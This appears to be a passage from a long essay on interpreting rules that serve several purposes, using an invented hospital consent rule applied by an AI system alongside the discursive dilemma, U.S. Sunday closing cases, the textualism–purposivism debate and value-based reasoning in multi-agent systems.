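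Schauer's definitions compare a rule with the justification behind it, but the consent rule has three justifications. It can therefore be over-inclusive for one party's purpose and exactly right for another's. An official who looks past the rule to its justifications may then find three different answers.

### Four requests for a record

The following cases and scores are invented for illustration. Each score measures how much better withholding the record serves one purpose than releasing it would, so a negative score means that release is better.

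| Request | Privacy (patients) | Clear authorisation (lawyers) | Open speech (doctors) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer asks without the patient's consent | +4 | +3 | +3 | +10 |
| The patient has consented on video but not in writing | −2 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| The patient is unconscious and an emergency doctor asks | +1 | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| The patient signed the form without understanding it | +4 | −2 | +2 | +4 |

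The employer's request is the kind of case everyone had in mind when they agreed on the rule. In the video case, we suppose that the hospital filmed the request from the patient with both hands in plaster. The rule is over-inclusive there for all three purposes, since even the lawyers have good evidence of consent.

In the emergency, the rule is over-inclusive only for the doctors' purpose. Patients confide in doctors largely so that doctors can treat them, and they would have less reason to confide if the hospital withheld the information when they needed it most. But the lawyers have no evidence that anyone authorised the release, and privacy is a slight reason against releasing the information because the patient has not agreed.

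When a patient has signed without understanding, the rule is under-inclusive for privacy and open speech. It still works for the lawyers, who want staff to be able to rely on signed forms. Strictly, a signed form permits release but doesn't require it. The next table counts this case as a decision to release because the system normally sends the record once it has the form.

The system could decide these cases by at least five methods:

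- It could follow the wording.
- It could depart from the wording only if all three parties would prefer that.
- It could do what most of the parties prefer.
- It could add up the scores, and withhold the record if the total is positive.
- It could find the party that loses most from each action, and choose the action for which that loss is smaller.

In the table, W means withhold and R means release.

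| Method | Employer | Video consent | Emergency | Signed without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | W | W | W | R |
| Depart only if all agree | W | R | W | R |
| Majority | W | R | W | W |
| Highest total | W | R | R | W |
| Smallest worst loss | W | R | R | W |

All five methods refuse the employer, and only strict adherence to the wording refuses the patient who consented on video. The methods disagree about the emergency because the patients and lawyers prefer to withhold the record, but the doctors, who want it released, have more at stake. Majority voting withholds the record because it counts the patients' mild preference as much as the doctors' strong one. Adding up the scores favours release, since 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. Under the last method, the doctors lose 5 if the record is withheld and the lawyers lose 3 if it is released, so the system again releases it.

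Allowing departures from the wording only by unanimous agreement favours whichever party the wording suits whenever the parties disagree, although it sounds the fairest method to parties who agreed only on the wording. It corrects the rule in the video case, where nobody wants to follow it. In both cases that divide the parties, the wording suits the lawyers, and the method produces the same four decisions the lawyers would have made alone.

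The other methods of compromise also match the choices of a single party. Majority voting gives the same results as serving privacy alone, and the last two methods give the same results as serving open speech alone. Someone who saw only these four decisions could not tell whether the system was balancing the parties' interests or favouring one of them, and a model trained only on these decisions could not learn which it was. The matches are partly a coincidence of the numbers. If privacy mildly favoured releasing a record and the other two purposes favoured withholding it, majority voting would no longer match the patients' choice.

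The result of majority voting also depends on how the hospital counts votes. In the table, each party has one vote. If every person had a vote, the patients would outnumber everyone else, and their purpose would prevail whenever it conflicted with the staff's.

The last two methods need scores on a common scale. Suppose we halve the doctors' scores. The doctors still prefer the same action in every case and still care more about the emergency than about the other requests. But the total in the emergency is now 1 + 3 − 2.5 = +1.5, so the system withholds the record. The last method also switches to withholding, because the doctors now lose 2.5 if the record is withheld, which is less than the 3 the lawyers lose if it is released. The other three methods give the same answers, since they use only the direction of each party's preference.

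More generally, if we multiply the doctors' scores by a number k, the total in the emergency is 4 − 5k. Adding the scores favours release only if k is greater than 0.8. Minimising the worst loss favours release if 5k is greater than 3, or k is greater than 0.6. With k at 0.7, the two methods disagree, although they gave identical answers in the table. The decision in the emergency therefore depends on how many points of privacy or clear authorisation we think a point of open speech is worth, which the rule does not specify.

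We could try to be fair by giving every party the same range, so that each party's strongest preference counts as 5. We would multiply the patients' scores by 5/4 and the lawyers' by 5/3, and leave the doctors' alone. The total in the emergency becomes 1.25 + 5 − 5 = +1.25, so the system withholds the record. But this assumes that the lawyers have as much at stake in their most important case as the doctors have in theirs, which the doctors could reasonably deny. A computer can combine the scores, but somebody must first choose a scale, which requires judging how much each party has at stake. The parties would also have a motive to exaggerate their scores if they knew the scores would decide the matter.

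### Voting on what the rule is for

The parties may have no answer as a group to the question of what the rule is for, even if each has a clear answer of its own. An official therefore may not be able to avoid these problems by asking them for the rule's purpose and then serving it.

List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, imagines a legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. One third of its members want to protect it for scientific reasons, another third for religious reasons and the rest for economic reasons. Each member thinks their own reason is enough and rejects the other two. They vote unanimously to protect the habitat. They then try to agree on a declaration of their reasons, but a majority rejects each version.

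The same thing happens at the hospital if each party holds only its own reason. "Yes" in the table means the party thinks a purpose is enough to justify the rule.

| | Privacy | Clear authorisation | Open speech | Keep the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Lawyers** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Doctors** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | No | No | No | Yes |

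An official who looked for "the purpose" by majority vote would find none. If the official concluded that a rule without a purpose should be dropped, the hospital would abandon a rule that everyone supports. This result depends on the parties rejecting one another's reasons. The lawyers probably give privacy some weight, but they may not think it justifies the paperwork. If they did, privacy would win by two votes to one. An official who then treated privacy as the purpose would withhold the record in the emergency and ignore the doctors' purpose.

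The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, generalising a paradox that legal scholars had found in the decisions of courts with several judges. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he uses it to show that the ideal of deliberative democracy is ambiguous, because after a debate people could either vote directly on the conclusion or vote on the premises and let those results settle the conclusion. List calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures, and associates the first with agreements of Sunstein's kind, which leave the reasons undecided.

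The procedures can also give different results when a decision requires every premise to be true. Suppose a three-member hospital committee must decide whether a patient's consent was valid, which requires that it was both informed and voluntary. One member thinks it was only informed, another only voluntary, and the third both. A majority thinks the consent was informed and a majority thinks it was voluntary, but only one member thinks it was valid.

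List also calculates how likely such disagreements are. Suppose a rule has three possible justifications, and each appeals to 30% of people independently of the others. The chance that a person accepts none is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about 66% have some reason to support the rule. In a large group, a majority will almost certainly support the rule while a majority rejects each reason. With three reasons, this holds whenever the chance that a person accepts each one is between about 21% and 50%. The problem disappears in large groups if one reason appeals to more than half of the people. In real groups, people influence one another's opinions and one reason often stands out, so although the calculation shows when to expect the paradox, it doesn't measure how common it is.

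A cleverer way of voting would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. As List restates them for groups of three or more, the procedure must:

- accept any combination of views that people might consistently hold;
- use the same voting rule for every question;
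- count everyone equally;
- answer every question on the agenda;
- give answers that are consistent with one another.

A group therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on what to do and not on the reasons, as in the majority method in the four hospital cases. With three parties and two options, this always produces an answer, but an answer without reasons offers little guidance for the next case. The group could accept a reason only when everyone agrees on it, and otherwise leave the purpose undecided. It could also talk in the hope that people's views will move closer together. List thinks this may sometimes work, but not when the original disagreement is too deep.

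The rule may have a good justification even if a vote on the reasons fails. List gives the example of a panel of scientists who must judge whether there will be significant global warming, which could have any of several causes. Each scientist is more likely than not to detect the warming, but less likely than not to identify its cause. If a large panel votes on each cause separately, it will probably reject them all and wrongly conclude that there will be no warming, but if it votes directly on whether there will be warming, it will probably be right. The parties at the hospital might similarly be good at judging whether a rule works but not why it does.

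### Sunday closing laws in the United States

American Sunday closing laws had several purposes. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), seven department store employees challenged their convictions for selling goods on a Sunday. They argued that the law served Christianity and so violated the First Amendment's ban on laws that establish a religion.

Maryland's Sunday laws had religious origins. The state passed its first law on Sunday activities in 1649 under the title "An Act concerning Religion", and in 1961 the relevant part of its code still had the heading "Sabbath Breaking". But Sunday laws had gained other supporters over time. Labour groups and trade associations had backed recent legislation in New Jersey. In Britain, a federation of grocers promoted a Sunday trading act in 1936, with the support of a shop workers' union. The MP who introduced it said that thousands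 of shopkeepers hated opening on Sundays, but had to because their neighbours did.

Some supporters of Sunday laws worked together despite having different reasons. In a separate opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter described an 1889 international congress in Paris where religious conservatives and socialists jointly demanded Sunday as the weekly day of rest. The preamble to a Massachusetts act of 1792 gave both kinds of reason, praising the day for "relaxation from labour" as well as for worship. Frankfurter wrote that history had made these laws "the vehicle of mixed and complicated aspirations".

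The Court upheld the Maryland law. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that such laws began as religious ones, but found that their present purpose was to provide a uniform day of rest. He pointed to the many exceptions, such as the bathing beaches, amusement parks, bingo and slot machines that the store's county allowed on Sundays, which seem unlikely to help anyone keep the Sabbath.

The employees replied that the state could require everyone to rest one day in seven and let each person choose the day. Warren agreed that this would be enough if the state only wanted people to have a break from work. But the state also wanted a common day of rest, when families could be together and commerce was quiet. The difference hardly mattered to workers who would have taken Sunday off anyway, but it mattered a great deal to shopkeepers who already rested on Saturday.

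Some of these shopkeepers, Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia who sold clothing and home furnishings, brought a companion case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961). Their religion required them to close from nightfall on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, and they made up some of the lost trade by opening on Sunday. A 1959 Pennsylvania law barred them from selling their goods on Sundays. Abraham Braunfeld said this would put him out of business. The merchants asked for an exemption for people whose religion required them to rest on another day.

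Even supporters of the law with no interest in religion could disagree about whether it should apply to these merchants. Those who wanted each person to have a weekly rest did not need the law to cover the merchants, who already had one. Those who wanted a quiet day that everyone shared would find that the merchants' open shops interfered with it, at least a little. And a shopkeeper who supported Sunday closing to stop rivals from opening had as much reason to want these shops closed as any others.

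The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the merchants' claim, though no opinion had a majority. In the lead opinion, Warren, writing for four justices, thought an exemption might well undermine the common day of rest. He also predicted that the police would have two or more days to watch, and that exempt shops might gain an advantage over competitors. Some owners might then feign religious beliefs, and officials would have to investigate their sincerity. Warren acknowledged that an exemption might be the wiser policy, but did not think the Constitution required it.

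Justice William Brennan dissented on this point. He argued that Pennsylvania could not be defending its interest in having everyone rest one day a week, because the merchants' religion already made them do so. That left only "the mere convenience of having everyone rest on the same day", which he thought was far too slight a reason to make people choose between their business and their religion.

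Brennan and Warren agreed that the law had a secular purpose, but they described and weighed it differently. The description mattered because, under Warren's test, a general law with a secular purpose is valid even if it indirectly burdens a religion, unless the state could achieve that purpose without the burden. Exempting people who rest on Saturday is compatible with a weekly rest for everyone, but less clearly compatible with a common day of quiet. Calling the purpose "a day of rest" would have hidden the disagreement, much as "trust in the hospital" hides the differences between patients, lawyers and doctors.

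The justices were deciding whether the law was constitutional, and they had no doubt that its wording covered the merchants. The case therefore does not show how an official should interpret a rule whose purposes conflict, but it does show that the people who make a rule can deal with such a conflict themselves. Brennan counted 34 states with general Sunday laws, 21 of which had exemptions of the kind the merchants wanted, and nobody had told the Court that those 21 states were noticeably noisier. A police officer there who found a Jewish merchant's shop open on a Sunday could consult the exemption instead of deciding which kind of rest the law was for.

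## Should the wording govern because it is all the parties agreed on?

The 21 states that exempted Saturday observers from their Sunday laws put the exemption in writing. Often, though, nobody foresees the case that will divide a rule's supporters, and an official has to decide whether to apply wording that serves one party's purpose and defeats another's. Many American judges would apply the wording, and one of their main reasons is that it is all everybody agreed to.

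### No vehicles in the park

The best-known dispute about wording and purpose took place in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought judges could simply apply the rule in the core, but had to consider what the law ought to be in the penumbra.

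Lon Fuller replied with the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so most people would call it a vehicle. But Fuller doubted that the rule kept it out, and argued that nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. If he is right, even the core of the rule's meaning depends on its purpose.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller picked an awkward example, since a truck that patriots have fixed to a pedestal may have stopped being a vehicle. Fuller has a better example, in which a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep, whatever the rule's purpose. Schauer adds that such examples trouble us only because words have a meaning apart from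 that purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. The real question is what an official should do when clear words give a bad result. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to identify even a rule's clear cases, though he did not think every legal system had to. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, started Schauer's article convinced that Hart was right and finished it on Fuller's side.

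Today's opposing camps are the textualists and the purposivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, textualists will not depart from a clear text even when it seems to conflict with the legislature's purpose, while purposivists read the words in light of that purpose. In the classic version of purposivism, by Henry Hart (a different Hart) and Albert Sacks, a judge assumes that the legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" and works out what they would have been trying to achieve.

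Hart and Fuller's examples assume that each rule has one purpose. Suppose instead that the park's neighbours supported the vehicle ban for quiet, and parents supported it for their children's safety. The truck on its pedestal bothers neither group. A silent electric van bothers only the parents, so an official who looks behind the words for the rule's purpose has to choose between quiet and safety. The textualists' argument from compromise is about rules like this.

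### The argument from compromise

The argument has five steps:

1. A legislature has many members, who support a bill for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.
2. Members who care about one aim often have to accept limits on it to win the votes of members who care about another.
3. The enacted words record where those limits fall, and nothing else records them as reliably.
4. A judge who stretches or narrows the words to advance one aim therefore moves a limit that somebody may have bargained for.
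5. Judges have no authority to do that, so they should follow the words when they are clear.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and one of the argument's early defenders, wrote in 1984, "What Congress wanted was the compromise, not the objectives of the contending interests." Selby's *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?* quotes this line and traces how the argument developed. It began as advice about how to determine what Congress intended. Later textualists, above all John Manning, made it an argument about what the U.S. Constitution requires, which would hold even if most legislators had never intended the result.

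Suppose the hospital's doctors had wanted any clear consent to be enough, but the lawyers had insisted on the word "written". That word shows how far the doctors gave way. If the AI system accepts a spoken request because this encourages patients to speak openly, it gives the doctors something they asked for and didn't get.

Waldron (1995), in *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation*, gives the fullest defence of the claim that only the words are reliable. Members of a large assembly may share little besides a language, so they need a fixed text to be sure they are all debating and voting on the same thing. The assembly as a body passes only that text, and the hopes some members had when they voted are not part of what it did.

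Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, accepts that words have meaning only in context, but distinguishes two kinds of context: evidence about how a reasonable person uses words and evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems. Manning would give priority to evidence about word use, because only the detail of the words lets legislators set firm limits to a deal. If judges tidy up awkward clauses to fit a law's overall aim, legislators can no longer agree to pursue that aim only up to a point.

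As Selby reconstructs Manning's constitutional argument, a minority can often block a bill because it must pass both houses of Congress and go to the president, and small states have as many senators as large ones. The minority can therefore demand concessions as "the price of assent", and a court that later makes the statute more coherent may take those concessions away. Manning needs this argument about minorities because he concedes that the procedure for passing laws determines only which texts are law, not how judges should read them.

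The court decision usually cited is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). Police arrested a woman for selling cocaine, then arrested her again for selling heroin while she was out on bond. A recent statute required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who committed a felony while on release. The trial judge used an older statute to suspend the extra sentence and gave her two years' probation. An appeals court relied on its understanding of the new law's broad purposes to hold that the law had removed the judge's power to suspend the sentence. The Supreme Court disagreed because the wording of the two statutes did not conflict.

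Lawyers remember the case for the remark that no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs. Congress wanted to punish crimes committed on bail more heavily, but not necessarily at the expense of judges' discretion over sentences. The case supports textualism less than the remark suggests, because the Court also found that the record of the law's passage showed "with unusual clarity" that Congress had not meant to repeal the older power. The wording and the history led to the same answer, so the justices did not have to choose between them.

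Judges disagreed about which aim to advance in a more recent case, *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Kovner (2025), a federal judge who once clerked for the textualist justice Antonin Scalia, discusses it in the lecture *Are We All Textualists Now?* Congress had made it easier for drug offenders to receive less than the usual minimum sentence, provided that the offender "does not have" three things: more than four points of criminal history, a prior three-point offence, and a prior two-point violent offence. Six justices read this to mean that any one of these disqualifies an offender, while the other three justices thought an offender must have all of them to be disqualified.

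The majority argued that its reading separated serious offenders from less serious ones. The dissent began by describing the law as a historic reform meant to reduce the prison population. Each side accused the other of arguing from purpose, and Kovner thinks both accusations were right. Both purposes are plausible, and some members of Congress surely voted for each. But neither purpose is specific enough to settle how much shorter sentences should be or where to draw the line between offenders. The argument from compromise is convincing on this point, because a judge who knows that a law has two aims that limit each other still doesn't know where one gives way to the other.

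### Officials who make mistakes

There are other reasons to follow the wording, and they would apply even if nobody had bargained over it. Schauer describes entrenched rules, which officials follow even when doing so fails to serve the rules' own justification. Schauer argues that we sometimes have to accept a bad result to prevent judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting a rule to get what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is the best outcome. Schauer compares this with the view that justice is best served when lawyers fight for their clients and leave justice to the court. A legal system may likewise do better overall if its judges do not always aim at the best result.

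Some invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose the consent rule, as worded, requires the hospital's system to refuse 1,000 requests, and 20 of them deserve an exception by a standard all three groups accept. If the system keeps to the wording, it makes 20 mistakes. Suppose that, when allowed to depart from the wording, it correctly grants 18 of the 20 but also wrongly grants 5% of the other 980. That is 49 wrong releases and 2 wrong refusals, or 51 mistakes.

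At a false-exception rate of 1%, the system would make about 12 mistakes, and the hospital would do better to give it discretion. The break-even rate is 18/980, or about 1.8%. If sending a record wrongly is five times as bad as withholding one wrongly, the break-even rate falls to under 0.4%. If good exceptions are rare enough, then, an official who is right nearly all the time can still do more harm than good by making exceptions. But the calculation needs an agreed standard for what counts as a mistake, and in the emergency case the doctors and the lawyers would disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

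In *Legality* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that the choice of interpretive method should depend on trust. He thinks of laws as plans, which people need partly because they doubt one another's judgment and good faith. The less trust the designers of a legal system placed in a kind of official, the less discretion those officials should have in reading the law. A hospital that makes a second clerk check every release has shown limited trust in its clerks, so a clerk who reads an exception into the consent rule is taking a power that the hospital chose to withhold. This applies even to a clerk with excellent judgment, because Shapiro's test depends on the trust actually shown in the system.

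### How much the parties agreed on

The argument from compromise assumes that the parties at least agreed on the words. In *Plural Agents, Private Intentions, and Legal Interpretation*, Soames (2023) imagines lawmakers passing a tax on fruit with the support of two equal groups. One group has heard, from a source it thinks authoritative, that the bill uses "fruit" in the biological sense, which includes tomatoes. The other has heard that the bill uses the word as cooks do, which exempts them. The lawmakers all voted for the same word without agreeing on whether it covered tomatoes.

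On Waldron's account, a judge can decide this case by asking what a competent reader would take the word to mean and applying that meaning to everyone. One group then gets a law it never meant to pass. That may be fair, since both groups knew that others would read the text. But the judge is no longer enforcing what the parties agreed on, because they had no agreement about tomatoes.

Selby objects to protecting a legislative bargain just because the wording might reflect one. The main example is *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about the Affordable Care Act. The Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance on an exchange "established by the State", but in many states the federal government ran the exchange. Read literally, the phrase denied credits to residents of those states and seriously undermined the law. An appeals court that had considered the same question adopted the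 literal reading, saying that legislation often involves compromises that courts must respect. But nobody had found evidence that any legislator had bargained for this result, and the only sign of a compromise was the odd wording.

Textualists reply that any odd clause might have been a concession made to win somebody's vote, and that nobody can find out afterwards whether it was. Selby agrees that courts should respect a compromise that the record reveals. For example, Congress once considered letting regulators challenge fees that investment advisers charged mutual funds if the fees were not "reasonable". The House dropped that language after the industry objected, and Congress settled on a "fiduciary duty" instead. But Selby sees no reason why protecting minorities requires courts to protect every bargain that might exist, including ones the public could not have known about.

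Selby seems right about this. Following the words can also undo a deal. If the phrase in the Affordable Care Act was a slip, some legislators made concessions to get tax credits for people in every state, and a literal reading would have taken the credits away from many of those people. The Supreme Court avoided that result by six votes to three. A judge who can't tell whether a phrase is a slip or a concession risks upsetting a bargain either way, and needs evidence about which is more likely.

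In *Textual Gerrymandering*, Eskridge and Nourse (2021) want judges to consult what they call republican evidence, which shows how the legislators who wrote a statute explained it to ordinary readers. They don't want judges to return to searching for one intention behind each law. They also doubt that textualism restrains judges as much as its defenders hope, because judges still choose which piece of text to focus on and which context to read it in. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers. The justices wrote three opinions claiming to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, but disagreed about what that meaning was.

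Public explanations can show that a clause was a concession, since a sponsor may say that the bill stops short of something to satisfy its critics. They are less useful when sponsors gave different explanations to different audiences. If the hospital told patients that the consent rule was for privacy and told staff that it was for clear records, a judge who reads both announcements will still find two purposes.

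In *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, Fallon (2019) argues that textualists and purposivists make the same mistake. When a friend says "Alex was a big help", we decide whether the remark is sincere or ironic from what we think the friend intended. Both camps admit that a legislature usually has no such intention, yet both interpret its words as if there were a speaker. Purposivists invent a purpose for the legislature, and textualists invent an "objective" intention. Fallon concludes that disputes over hard cases are really about which invented meaning would make it most legitimate for courts and governments to enforce the law.

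If Fallon is right, a textualist judge in a hard case cannot claim to be only reporting what the parties agreed. The judge has chosen a way of reading and needs to defend that choice on grounds such as fairness or democracy. Manning's argument about minorities is such a defence, so it survives the criticism, but it has to be weighed against other considerations. The criticism is also weaker when the words are clear. For example, a reader can see that a patient's spoken request is not written consent without inventing an intention.

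### A legislature with its own point of view

The argument from compromise starts from the claim that a legislature's members have different reasons, which is hard to deny. But a group might have a purpose that differs from those of its members. Collins and Tan defend this idea in *Legislative Intent and Agency*. They distinguish the legislators, a changing collection of people, from the legislature, which continues to exist when its members leave.

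Collins and Tan adopt functionalism, the view that an intention consists in its connections with other attitudes and dispositions, and need not be located in a brain. For example, if I intend to eat cake, I believe that I can eat it, I prefer eating it to not eating it, and I'm disposed to put it in my mouth. A legislature's procedures also give it a large web of connected commitments, which Collins and Tan call its rational point of view. The intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits with the legislature's other commitments, and may differ from what any member thought.

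This avoids several difficulties with inferring a legislature's purpose from its members' intentions. Members disagree, many haven't read the bill, and some hide what they want for strategic reasons. Even if they all wanted the same thing, that would not necessarily be the legislature's purpose, just as a political opinion shared by everyone at a university would not necessarily be the university's opinion.

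The hospital might have a point of view in this sense. Suppose its other policies let doctors treat unconscious patients without consent and require staff to give emergency doctors whatever help they need. The consent rule, read together with those policies, probably has an exception for emergencies, even if the lawyers never thought of one. The AI system would then have an answer without having to rank the three groups.

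Manning's objection applies to this method. Collins and Tan hold that a rational agent tends to make its commitments more coherent, though never completely coherent. But parties who strike a compromise often agree to something incoherent, and may have had to. If the lawyers had refused an emergency exception when someone proposed it, reading the exception in for the sake of coherence would undo their success in keeping it out. Collins and Tan also leave open whether judges should follow legislative intent at all. Their theory helps most where a group's other commitments bear on a case and its members never fought over it.

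### Exceptions that nobody would oppose

In the video case from the hospital, all three purposes favour releasing the record even though the patient has not signed a form. The argument from compromise is that the system should keep to the wording because departing from it takes a concession away from someone. Here no party would lose anything it wants to keep, so the argument gives the system no reason to refuse.

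Fallon gives an example of an exception that both parties accept without stating. Two parents agree to tell their daughter Carol that she is grounded for two weeks. One mentions that she may still go to church and to music lessons, and the other says, "Of course." Suppose instead that they had never mentioned church, and Carol asks one of them about it while the other is out. Fallon thinks the exception was already part of what the parents meant, because they both took it for granted.

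But suppose one parent wanted Carol to think about what she had done, and the other wanted to keep her away from certain friends. Carol asks to spend Saturday alone at the library. That suits the first parent but may worry the second if the friends go there too, so the parent at home cannot say "of course" for both. The exception for church was safe because neither parent's reason counted against it.

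Textualists disagree about cases like the video. Some, including Scalia, have accepted a narrow doctrine that lets judges depart from words that produce absurd results, but Manning rejects it. A judge who thinks everybody would welcome an exception may have failed to imagine why someone would not. The lawyers might oppose even a harmless exception because they expect staff to stretch it. This is a reason for the official to be careful about claiming that everyone agrees, but not a reason to refuse an exception when the official can confirm the agreement by asking.

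Cases that nobody bargained over are harder. If nobody thought about unconscious patients when the hospital made its rule, withholding the record in the emergency does not honour anyone's concession. Fallon (2016) defends a tradition in which courts act as "junior partners" of Congress, reading its statutes so that they work sensibly and justly in circumstances Congress probably did not foresee. A textualist can answer that the parties knew unforeseen cases would arise, and chose "written consent" when they could have asked for "adequate consent", which would have left room for judgment. Someone who prefers a definite rule to a vague one accepts some bad results in exchange for predictability.

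Letting the wording govern is reasonable if the parties chose between the two phrases. Often they did not, and then an official cannot avoid favouring one party. Suppose the hospital can change the rule only if all three groups consent. The lawyers can then block an exception for ever if the system follows the words in the emergency, and the doctors can block the removal of an exception if the system makes one. Following the words therefore gives the lawyers a veto they never bargained for, even though it looks neutral because it requires no visible choice.

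Even committed textualists fill such gaps with purposes. *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), which Kovner argued for the government and lost, concerned a statute that let the government deport people convicted under state laws "relating to" drugs that federal law controls. Kansas controlled 306 drugs, including nine that federal law did not. Congress might have cared most about deporting everyone whose conviction involved a federally controlled drug, or about sparing everyone whose conviction did not. Kovner thinks the text doesn't show which. The Court read the statute narrowly, citing its "context" and history, and Scalia joined the opinion. In Kovner's view, the justices were inferring what Congress would have wanted, although they never used the word "purpose".

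### What people say the rule was for

If officials act on the parties' purposes, the parties have a motive to misstate them. Once the hospital's doctors learn that the system releases records for the sake of open speech, they can describe any delay that annoys them as a threat to open speech. The lawyers can call any departure from the forms a legal risk. They may not be lying, since people tend to remember their reasons for agreeing to something in ways that suit their present interests.

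The words do not have this weakness, because the parties fixed them before anyone knew which disputes would arise. Textualists also regard the speeches and committee reports that accompany a bill as easy to manipulate. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* points out that some legislators try hard to hide their specific intentions about a provision, but the legislature still produces a text that judges can read. According to Manning, whom Selby quotes, the Supreme Court uses these speeches and reports less freely than it once did, but has concluded that nobody has shown them to be inherently unreliable in every context.

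How much a statement about a law's meaning proves depends partly on when it was made. In 2015 *The New York Times* interviewed more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans who had worked on the Affordable Care Act, and the interviews suggested that the disputed phrase was a drafting error. By then the Supreme Court was about to decide the case, so the law's supporters had a strong reason to call the phrase a mistake. The interviews are still useful evidence because some of the people were Republicans, whose party opposed the law. But a similar statement made in 2010 to colleagues whose votes the sponsors needed would have been stronger evidence, because a sponsor who exaggerated the bill's reach to please future judges might have lost those votes.

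The evidence Eskridge and Nourse favour has some of this advantage, because opponents are listening when legislators explain a law to the public while it is under debate. An official at the hospital could apply the same test by giving more weight to the minutes of the meeting where the groups adopted the rule than to anything they say after a dispute begins.

Relying only on the words creates a different temptation, which is to slip an odd phrase into a long bill and hope that nobody notices. If courts enforce every such phrase as a possible bargain, a party can gain this way without offering anything in return. Asking for some evidence of a bargain makes this trick less likely to work, which is another reason to prefer Selby's position to the stricter one.

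### When one company writes the rules

A company that consults many people before writing rules for its AI models resembles a legislature in some ways. The people it consults want different things, and so do its own lawyers, engineers and policy staff. The first step of the argument from compromise therefore applies to the company too, as does the point from *Pulsifer* that a list of aims does not show where one gives way to another.

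The claim that the words record a bargain mostly does not apply when a company writes the rule. People who answer its questionnaire cannot vote on the final text or block it. They may influence the wording, but they give up nothing in exchange, and the company can ignore them. Manning's constitutional argument depends on the minority's power to refuse, so it gives these people no claim to the exact words. The argument might apply within the company if one department could stop publication and agreed only after the text was changed. It could also apply to an outside group that secured a particular clause in return for its support, provided there is some record of that exchange.

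A company is also better placed than Congress to explain what it meant. It can publish its reasons with the rule, and it can revise a bad sentence without winning a majority in two chambers. That weakens the claim that only the wording is reliable. But if a model does something embarrassing, its developer may be tempted to say that the rule always had a different purpose. People who relied on the published wording would then have a complaint, even though they were never parties to a bargain. Reasons the company published with the rule therefore deserve more weight than reasons it gives after an incident.

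Schauer's and Shapiro's arguments carry over best, because neither depends on how many people wrote the rule. A developer can ask how often a model would see exceptions that aren't there, and how bad those mistakes would be. It can grant the model more discretion where it has more reason to trust it. It might reasonably decide that the model should follow some rules to the letter, such as the hospital's ban on sending records to employers without consent, and use judgment about others.

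An organization that consults users about its rules can't defend the letter of every rule as a promise to them. A thousand users who commented on a draft for different reasons did not agree on its wording, and some may never have seen the final version.

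## How do multi-agent systems connect norms to the values of different agents?

A model that is meant to follow some rules to the letter and use judgment about others needs a basis for that judgment. One option is to store each rule together with the values behind it. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems have tried several ways of doing this. These systems are groups of interacting agents, human or software, that act under explicit norms. The hospital is an example, since doctors, clerks, insurers and the AI system all handle records under the consent rule.

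### Removing actions, penalising them and arguing about them

The simplest way to enforce a norm in software is to remove the forbidden action. The hospital's system would have no command for releasing a record without a signed form. Nobody could then break the rule, even for the patient who can't sign because both hands are in plaster.

A more flexible design keeps the action available but penalises it. Suppose an agent tries to maximise its points and loses 10 points for a release without a form. It will break the rule whenever it expects to gain more than 10 points, whether by saving a life or by clearing a queue quickly. If the hospital raises the penalty to 50 to deter hurried clerks, it also deters emergency doctors. The hospital could reduce the penalty when the reason is good, but it would then have to specify which reasons qualify.

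Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that agents should reason about the values a norm serves, so that they can decide when and how to break it. Their model consists of states, which describe the situation at a given moment, and transitions between them. Every agent acts at each step, and their combined actions, called a joint action, determine the next state. The model uses joint actions because the effect of one agent's choice often depends on what the others choose. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other right. The model labels each transition to show whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value.

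Agents turn these marks into arguments. An argument for an action has the form "in this situation, do this, because the result will promote that value". The same agent or another may object that the action demotes a different value. In value-based argumentation, which Bench-Capon had developed earlier, an objection fails if the audience ranks the value behind the original argument above the value behind the objection. An "audience" here is an ordering of values, so two people who rank the values identically are one audience.

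In the main example, a stationary obstacle blocks a car's lane in a country where the norm is to drive on the left. The values are progress and the safety of the car's driver, the oncoming driver and pedestrians. The table gives illustrative marks for when another car is approaching and people are walking on the pavement.

| Action | Progress | Own safety | Oncoming driver's safety | Pedestrians' safety |
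|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull out to the right | + | − | − | 0 |
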